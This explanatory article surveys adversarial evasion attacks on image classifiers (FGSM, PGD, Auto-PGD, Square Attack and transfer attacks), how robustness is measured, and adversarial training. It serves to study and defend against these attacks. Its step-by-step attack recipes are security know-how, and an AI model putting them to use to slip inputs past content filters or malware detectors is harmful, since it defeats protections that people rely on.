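# Adversarial examples and evasion attacks: what FGSM, PGD and their successors show about the robustness of deep networks

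## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides, Mądry and Kolter show a neural network that labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. They multiply a pattern resembling television static by 0.005 and add it to the photograph, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The two photographs look the same to a person. The pattern is calculated from the network itself, and random static of the same strength would rarely have changed the label.

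An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model in this way, without interfering with its training. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training data or the model's parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and puts prompt-based attacks on generative systems such as chatbots in separate categories.

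Security is the obvious reason to study evasion, since people try to get malware past detectors and banned images past content filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two more. The first is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search for failures may find it. The second is to compare networks with people. The performance gap between them is far wider under attack than on ordinary test images, which suggests to Carlini and colleagues that networks reach their correct answers differently from people.

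### Loss, weights and inputs

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into a label. Each pixel of a colour picture is represented by three numbers, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The network combines the numbers through a series of layers, using adjustable constants called weights (often millions of them), and outputs one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

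Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, the network's scores become probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. If a picture of a pig gets 91% for "pig", the loss is about 0.09. If it gets 99% for "airliner", "pig" has at most 1% and the loss is at least 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many batches of pictures.

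An attack applies the same calculus to a different variable. In the notation of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the attacker holds the weights θ fixed and adds to the picture x a change δ from some allowed set Δ, where y is the correct label:

training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

The attacker therefore uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The procedure that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce this one with little extra computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction of the signs, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter ones. Ordinary training does nothing to counter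 either method, because it lowers the average loss only on unaltered pictures rather than on pictures an attacker has chosen.

### How large a change the attacker may make

The set Δ has to exclude changes that alter the right answer, or the attacker could replace the image with a picture of an airliner. Most experiments define Δ by a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and a budget ε (epsilon), the largest size they permit. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

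An image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. For these images, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker may then move every value at once, up or down, by as much as 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker move every value equally by less than 1% of its range, or a single value by half its range. Each budget allows changes that exceed the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε. Moving every value by the full ℓ∞ allowance gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while moving one value by half its range is nearly sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

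Research on adversarial examples often uses three datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). MNIST is older and easier, with 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. ImageNet is a large database of photographs, which classifiers typically sort into 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues halve the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for ImageNet.

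Earlier researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should survive any permitted change, but the budgets are still a convenience. A photograph turned by a few degrees looks unchanged to a person and may lie far outside both limits, and a malware writer can change any number of bytes as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Robustness within a norm limit is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

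### What the attacker knows and wants

The limit on changes is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defender claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 norm, an attack whose changes are small in ℓ∞ norm but larger than 1.5 in ℓ2 does not refute that claim, though it may reveal something useful about the model.

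The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attackers, who know the model's weights and can compute its gradients, and black-box attackers, who do not but may be able to submit inputs and see the resulting labels or probabilities. NIST adds gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights, and regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers nevertheless test mostly in the white-box setting. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same limit, since an attacker can always ignore what they know, but the reverse does not hold. Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security argument, also supports white-box testing. It holds that a defender should assume the opponent knows the whole design and keep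 secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. Getting the model to label the pig an airliner is harder than getting it to give any wrong label, and a targeted success also counts as an untargeted one.

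### The two papers of 2013

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters that two groups described in 2004. In 2013, two other groups independently found that gradients gave a general method for constructing such attacks.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from a security perspective in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted to the open archive in 2017. They used gradient descent to lower a classifier's continuous score for "malicious" while limiting the total distance from the original input. To demonstrate the attack, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine (SVM), which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, classified it as a 7. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

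Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers used counts of about 100 keywords in each file's internal structure. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the budget limited the number of additions. When the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. An attacker who didn't know the classifier, but trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by querying it, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge.

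In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label and used a standard numerical optimiser to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce it, rather than fixing a budget and looking for an error within it. They tried this on small MNIST networks, on AlexNet (the image classifier that had made deep learning famous the year before) and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and caused an error. One figure shows altered photographs of quite different subjects, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich".

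The first of their two most important comparisons is with random noise. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on that network. The errors therefore came from particular directions of change, which random testing would almost never hit.

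The other comparison tests whether an adversarial example computed on one model also fools another, an effect later called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. With the smallest changes that fooled the original network, the examples fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Under comparable noise, the error rate was 2 to 3%. When they enlarged the changes to size 0.1, the examples fooled the two networks 98% and 43% of the time, while noise of that size still gave an error rate below 3%. A quirk of one network or one training set could not produce these results. However, transfer was much weaker across disjoint data, and these were small networks on an easy task.

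Adversarial examples also fooled simple linear classifiers in the 2013 experiments, which was already evidence that the weakness isn't limited to deep networks. Even so, people often read the discovery as a flaw of deep networks in particular, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and running the model once on each input is enough to compute it. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs on which the model predicts the correct class for every change in Δ. This is harder to compute because Δ contains so many changes. With 17 possible settings for each of its 3,072 values (eight steps down to eight steps up), a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to 10^3,780 permitted versions. Exact calculation is NP-hard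 even for networks with a single layer, which means that every known exact method can take impractically long as the problem grows.

An attack is a search through those versions. If it turns up one that the model misclassifies, the question is closed for that picture, and a sceptic can check the result by running the model once. If it turns up none, either no such version exists or the search was not good enough, and the failure alone cannot show which. The share of pictures that survive an attack therefore includes every truly robust picture and perhaps some others. A certificate errs in the opposite direction. It is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output on a given input, so counting the correctly classified inputs that have one can leave out robust pictures but cannot let in fragile ones. Put together:

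certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

In Biggio and colleagues' experiments with malicious PDFs, neural networks at first looked much more robust than SVMs. This was because a network's score hardly varied across large regions of the input space, so the gradient there was close to zero and the attack's search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards the features of known harmless ones, the search could continue, and many more files evaded the same networks. Later researchers named the general problem gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist.

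Better attacks tighten the bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, though they usually need more computation. Running several attacks also helps if the evaluator combines the results properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first five of ten pictures and another on the last five. Each attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, so reporting the lower of the two figures also gives 50%, even though the model has failed on all ten pictures. Even the combined figure covers only the attacks the evaluator ran, while a defence must also withstand future attacks within its threat model.

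In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.23%. Its accuracy fell to 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A further attack by the model's developers lowered it to 66.56%. This small drop is some evidence that the measured upper bound was close to the model's true robust accuracy, though the true value could have been lower.

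Lower bounds can be too loose to be useful, a problem visible as early as 2013. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that multiplying together bounds on how much each layer of a network magnifies a change to its input gives a limit on the change in the output. If the product is small enough, it guarantees that no adversarial examples exist. They computed such bounds for eight layers of AlexNet. The product of the eight is roughly 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything about a visible image, though a large product does not show that adversarial examples exist either. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their leaderboard because the lower bound often falls far below the true robust accuracy on models that were not trained for certification.

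Robust accuracy, however well it is estimated, counts a picture as lost whether one permitted change fools the model or nearly all of them do. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) points out that a defence that removes most adversarial changes but leaves one per picture therefore scores 0%, the same as no defence. The paper proposes an additional measure, adversarial sparsity, to capture how common the successful changes are. Robust accuracy is still the relevant measure against an opponent who has time to search, because such an opponent needs only one working change.

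## Attacks on ordinary networks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and offered an explanation of why an attack that takes so little computation should work. The many-step version, PGD, has since become the usual test of robustness.

### One step along the signs

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and gᵢ for its i-th entry. For a small change δ, calculus gives an approximation:

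L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can influence only the sum. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The best change is therefore

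δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). FGSM adds this change to the picture.

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient entries because, when each value can change by at most ε, the approximate loss rises most if every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its sign. Suppose a picture has three values, with gradient entries 2, −1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. FGSM makes the change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the approximate loss by 0.35. A change proportional to the gradient has to shrink until its largest entry is 0.1. That gives (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) and a rise of only 0.2625, because the second and third values change by less than the limit allows. Under an ℓ2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others, so the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

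FGSM needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, which is far cheaper than the numerical optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues.

### Why small changes add up

Image files usually discard detail finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so changes that small shouldn't affect a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that even a linear classifier responds strongly to them if it has enough inputs. Such a classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because ε doesn't depend on n, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

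A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values. With weights of size m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each value shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but together they shift it by about 0.96 if all the changes push in the same direction. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be εm√n, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. If the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of one of two classes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%. The aligned change reduces this probability to 39% and reverses the decision, while the typical random change leaves it at 62%. This would explain why random noise was weak in the 2013 experiments.

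The argument assumes that the size of the weights, m, does not shrink as the number of inputs, n, grows. If m were proportional to 1/n, large images would be no easier to attack than small ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear that one step along the signs of the gradient should fool them too. Designers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

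"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that FGSM usually caused misclassification. The MNIST tests used ε = 0.25, a large budget that the paper justifies on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. A softmax classifier, a linear model that turns one weighted sum per class into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 pictures, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. FGSM also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph at ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses.

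"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a logistic regression trained to tell threes from sevens. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the ε limit, because the loss depends on the input only through one linear score. The 1% of digits that the model still classified correctly were therefore robust to any change within that limit.

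Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. This evidence is fairly weak, because FGSM works on any network whose loss rises over a distance of ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, whether or not the rise is linear. Later researchers tested the explanation more directly.

### Many steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

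The linear approximation is reliable only close to the original picture, so a full step of ε may overshoot. Suppose a model has a single input and its loss is L(δ) = δ − 2δ², where δ can range from −1 to 1. At the starting point, δ = 0, the loss is 0 and the slope, 1 − 4δ, is 1, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to δ = 1. The loss there is −1, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the input unchanged. (Cross-entropy cannot be negative, but only the comparison matters here.) An attack with a step of 0.25 moves to δ = 0.25 and recomputes the slope. The slope is now zero, so the attack stays there, with a loss of 0.125, the highest in the range.

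That step size happens to suit this loss. With a step of 0.2, the attack moves to 0.2, then to 0.4, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating between losses of 0.12 and 0.08. It never reaches the maximum unless someone reduces the step.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM into a multi-step attack called the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image and changes each pixel value by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. It then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range, computes a new gradient and repeats. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

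They compared the iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the pre-trained classifier Inception v3 and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but raising ε to 32 hardly reduced it further. Above that, accuracy fell towards zero, but the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The iterative method was more effective at every budget below 48, and its finer changes left the content of the images intact.

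Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, taking steps that raised the probability of the class to which the network originally gave the lowest probability. They chose this target because ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only get one breed of sled dog labelled as another. Even at fairly small budgets, the targetedattack made the network misclassify most pictures.

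PGD differs from the basic iterative method mainly in where it starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from a random point within the budget and treated the attack as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) In the ℓ∞ case it runs as follows:

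start: set each entry of δ to a random value between −ε and ε

step: δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ)

project: cut each entry of δ back to between −ε and ε, and each pixel value back to between 0 and 1

repeat: do the step and the projection K times

restart: go back to the start with new random values, and keep the best result of all the runs

The random start matters because the gradient at the original picture may point towards a poor maximum or be close to zero. The same procedure can follow a different path if it starts from another point in the allowed region.

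Each step of PGD is an FGSM step with a smaller size, α, instead of ε. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss and may lower a pixel value that it raised earlier.

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel value. If a pixel was originally 100 and ε is 8, the attack may use values from 92 to 108, so a step that would take the pixel from 107 to 109 ends at 108. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer than ε.

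The step size has to suit the number of steps. In one set of tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. These add up to 2.5ε, enough to cross the 2ε-wide allowed range from any starting point. Their main attack on MNIST used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Those steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, so a value that starts at one edge of the 0.6-wide range cannot reach the other.

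Each restart repeats all of PGD's steps, so twenty steps with ten restarts take 200 gradient computations per picture, while FGSM takes one. An evaluator who only needs a wrong label can stop as soon as one appears.

PGD's extra computation makes it a much stronger attack than FGSM on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 95.2% on clean pictures, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. For a narrower version, the figures were 92.7%, 27.5% and 0.8%. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have measured roughly nine times the wide network's accuracy under PGD. The gap also bears on the linear explanation, because if the loss were exactly linear across the allowed region, FGSM would have found the worst change and PGD could not have improved on it.

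### The claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack

Finding the worst allowed change to a deep network's input ought to be very hard, because the loss has many separate peaks and a gradient method can get stuck on any of them. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising, both on an ordinary network and on one they had trained on attacked inputs.

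For any one picture and network, the final losses were closely clustered, with no outliers. But the runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the region would be, and the changes to the picture were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two of these points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. An ordinary network thus has a great many different adversarial examples near a single picture, with about the same loss.

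From this the researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss (a first-order attack) will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, and in this sense they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects messages against opponents with realistic computing power rather than all conceivable opponents.

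The experiment gives the conjecture only limited support. It covered ten pictures, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher loss could exist. If three random starts in 100,000 led to a higher peak, the experiment would have had about a 5% chance of missing it. It would very likely have missed a peak that one start in a million reaches, though an attacker with a better search method might find it easily.

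Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed that PGD can fail even on a linear classifier with three classes. Moving the input one way may bring the first wrong class's score close to the correct one's without overtaking it, while moving it the other way lets the second wrong class win. PGD follows whichever slope it starts on, so it fails if it starts by moving towards the first wrong class. If half the starting points lead that way, PGD with two restarts succeeds only 75% of the time. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, PGD with two restarts fooled 96.16% of those it was possible to fool. The figure fell to 92.39% where only one of the wrong classes was within reach.

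Gowal and colleagues' remedy was to target each wrong class in turn, which always succeeds on a linear model but gave only a small advantage on deep networks. On the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had made robust by adversarial training, a well-tuned PGD attack with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts left an accuracy of 44.51%. Combining it with the class-by-class attack, at the same number of steps, lowered this to 44.03%. On the corresponding MNIST model, plain PGD was slightly stronger, leaving an accuracy of 88.21% compared with 88.36% for the combination. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the MNIST model's uneven loss, which made the number of restarts matter more than the choice of target.

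Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, focused on the step size instead. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. In the toy example above, this would free an attack stuck jumping between 0.2 and 0.4. Two halvings reduce the step from 0.2 to 0.05, and one step of that size from the point 0.2 reaches the maximum at 0.25.

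Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes on robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD always reached the highest loss, while the fixed-step attacks tended to level off at a lower loss, even with 1,000 steps. This contradicts the conjecture as Mądry and colleagues worded it, but the practical difference was modest. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy across 43 published models was 54.84% under the version of standard PGD that was most often the strongest, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD.

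Changing the loss had a much larger effect. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this ratio, so large scores alone cannot defeat the attack. On one published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with a targeted form of the new loss (at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031). Both attacks use only gradients, so a network can withstand PGD in its usual form and still fail badly against another first-order attack.

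Exact methods show that gradient attacks also miss adversarial examples for other reasons. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search as a mathematical problem. On small networks, given enough time, a solver can either find an adversarial example within the allowed changes or prove that none exists. On a range of robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, their solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack did. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of such a miss. The network still labelled PGD's worst version of a handwritten eight "eight", but a solver found a permitted version that the same network labelled "two". The successful changes occupied only a corner of the allowed region, and over much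 of the rest the gradient pointed away from that corner. These results do not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only attacks that rely on gradients, but they show that a network can survive PGD and still have adversarial examples.

PGD remains in wide use. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still calls it a canonical method for untargeted attacks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule recorded the whole path of PGD attacks rather than only their end points, using a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. The network with ordinary training classified 91.61% of clean pictures correctly, but none of 10,000 under a 20-step attack with three restarts, at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The first step usually changed the label.

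Durgule also trained one network on attacks of size 0.1 and another on attacks of size 0.2. Their average loss rose along very similar curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, yet at ε = 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. He concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but he was comparing curves recorded at ε = 0.1 with accuracies measured at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. He also ran no attack stronger than PGD, so his study cannot show whether PGD had found the worst changes. It does confirm, on one more dataset, that the loss levels off within 20 steps and that an ordinary network has almost no resistance.

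When a network's gradients are informative, a well-tuned PGD attack usually comes within about a percentage point of the better gradient methods, but when they aren't, its estimate of robust accuracy can be off by tens of points. Mądry and colleagues encountered this problem with their MNIST model. PGD with an ℓ2 limit failed to find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a limit large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used no gradients showed that the model was far more fragile. They suspected that the network had learned to compare pixels with a threshold, which flattens the loss and leaves PGD without a useful gradient.

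### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still use gradients by computing them on a different model. In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains or trains a substitute model for the same task, runs FGSM or PGD on it and submits the resulting image to the target. Under the linear explanation, this should work if models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because a change that lines up with one model's weights will then roughly line up with another's.

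Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between two maxout networks for MNIST, one with ordinary training and the other trained on FGSM examples. Examples computed on the second network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the first. This was less than half the 89.4% from a direct FGSM attack, but far above the error rate of around 1% on clean digits. Examples computed on the first network caused an error rate of only 19.6% on the second, but this was slightly higher than the 17.9% from attacking it directly with FGSM. The best direct attack should never do worse than a transferred one, so FGSM had not found the worst changes.

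How well a transfer attack works depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack their robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The direct attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on a separately trained copy of the network reduced it to 64.2% when the copy had the same robust training, but only to 86.0% when the copy was trained in the ordinary way. A defender who tested only with an ordinarily trained substitute would have concluded that the attack was almost harmless.

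Query-only attacks need no substitute model. The attacker submits altered pictures to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to try next. The attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and watching the scores, but a single estimate for a CIFAR-10 picture would take more than 3,000 queries. Square Attack, which Croce and Hein included in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. It alters a randomly placed square of the picture, queries the model and keeps the alteration if the scores have moved in the attacker's favour.

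With 5,000 queries per picture and no access to gradients, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the robust MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues to 88.56% at ε = 0.3. Auto-PGD, with full access to the weights and 100 steps, reduced it only to 90.57%, which again suggests that this model's gradients are misleading. Gradients were still of some use, since the PGD attack of Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.21% when allowed 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 44.75% accuracy compared with 53.10% for Square Attack.

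The attacker also needs to be able to send that many queries. Testing five thousand near-identical pictures is easy in a laboratory, but the operator of an online service could notice them or charge for them. Square Attack also requires scores, and some services return only a label. Other attacks need only labels, including the one that Mądry and colleagues used in their ℓ2 tests.

### What results on undefended networks can establish

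A successful attack on an ordinary network leaves little uncertainty about how robust the network is. The wide CIFAR-10 network was 3.5% accurate under PGD, so its true robust accuracy is between zero and 3.5%. Attacks have also succeeded against very different models, from linear classifiers for MNIST to Inception v3, and several teams have shown this with different methods.

The images that survive an attack are much harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) showed that FGSM and PGD often fail for numerical reasons even on ordinary networks, which were not designed to obstruct attacks. One cause is that the loss vanishes when the network is very confident in its prediction. Another is that a ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back, but a large step may switch it on, so the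 gradient computed before the step no longer describes the network after it. They compensated for the vanishing loss by aiming the attack at the second most likely class. To address the ReLU problem, they replaced the sharp corners in ReLUs and similar components with smooth curves when computing gradients.

The table gives their results for ordinarily trained networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales the values passing between layers.

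| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 84.75% | 19.50% | 8.74% | 2.55% | 1.67% |
| CIFAR-10, six layers with batch normalisation | 87.09% | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 11 layers | 50.32% | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.22% |

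Of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the one with batch normalisation looks the most robust under both standard attacks, but after correction it is less robust than the plain six-layer network under both. Anyone using the uncorrected figures to study whether batch normalisation helps against attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though every adversarial example behind them was genuine.

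Running PGD for too few steps can mislead in the same way. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a wide network for CIFAR-10 with an excessive penalty on large weights and compared it with one that had no penalty. After five steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the penalized network had an accuracy of 7.11% and the other 0.12%. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, which showed that the penalty had slowed the attack without making the network any more robust.

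## Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter the training images as the network learns, and trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. It is the most direct response to FGSM and PGD, but how much robustness it gives depends heavily on the attack used.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the attack inside the training problem:

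minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and training then adjusts the network as usual to minimize the worst loss the attacker can cause. Problems of this min-max form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

If the worst-case loss on a picture is below 0.69, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. When a network misclassifies a picture, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. But an attack may miss the worst change, so a low loss under attack does not guarantee robustness.

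*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives an exact formula for the maximum in the case of a linear classifier with two classes. The attacker's best change lowers the correct class's score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so robust training means minimising the usual loss with this amount subtracted from the score. Like an ordinary weight penalty, this discourages large weights. But a weight penalty keeps pushing the weights down however well the classifier is doing, while the subtraction hardly matters once the correct class's score is much larger than the amount subtracted. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on MNIST with ε = 0.25. When they instead penalised the first layer's weights, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%.

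Deep networks have no such formula, so the trainer uses an attack to estimate the maximum. With PGD, one step of training runs as follows:

attack: hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each picture in a small batch, from a new random start

loss: run the network on the attacked pictures and average the loss, using the original labels

update: hold the attacked pictures fixed and move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average

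repeat: discard the attacked pictures and take the next batch

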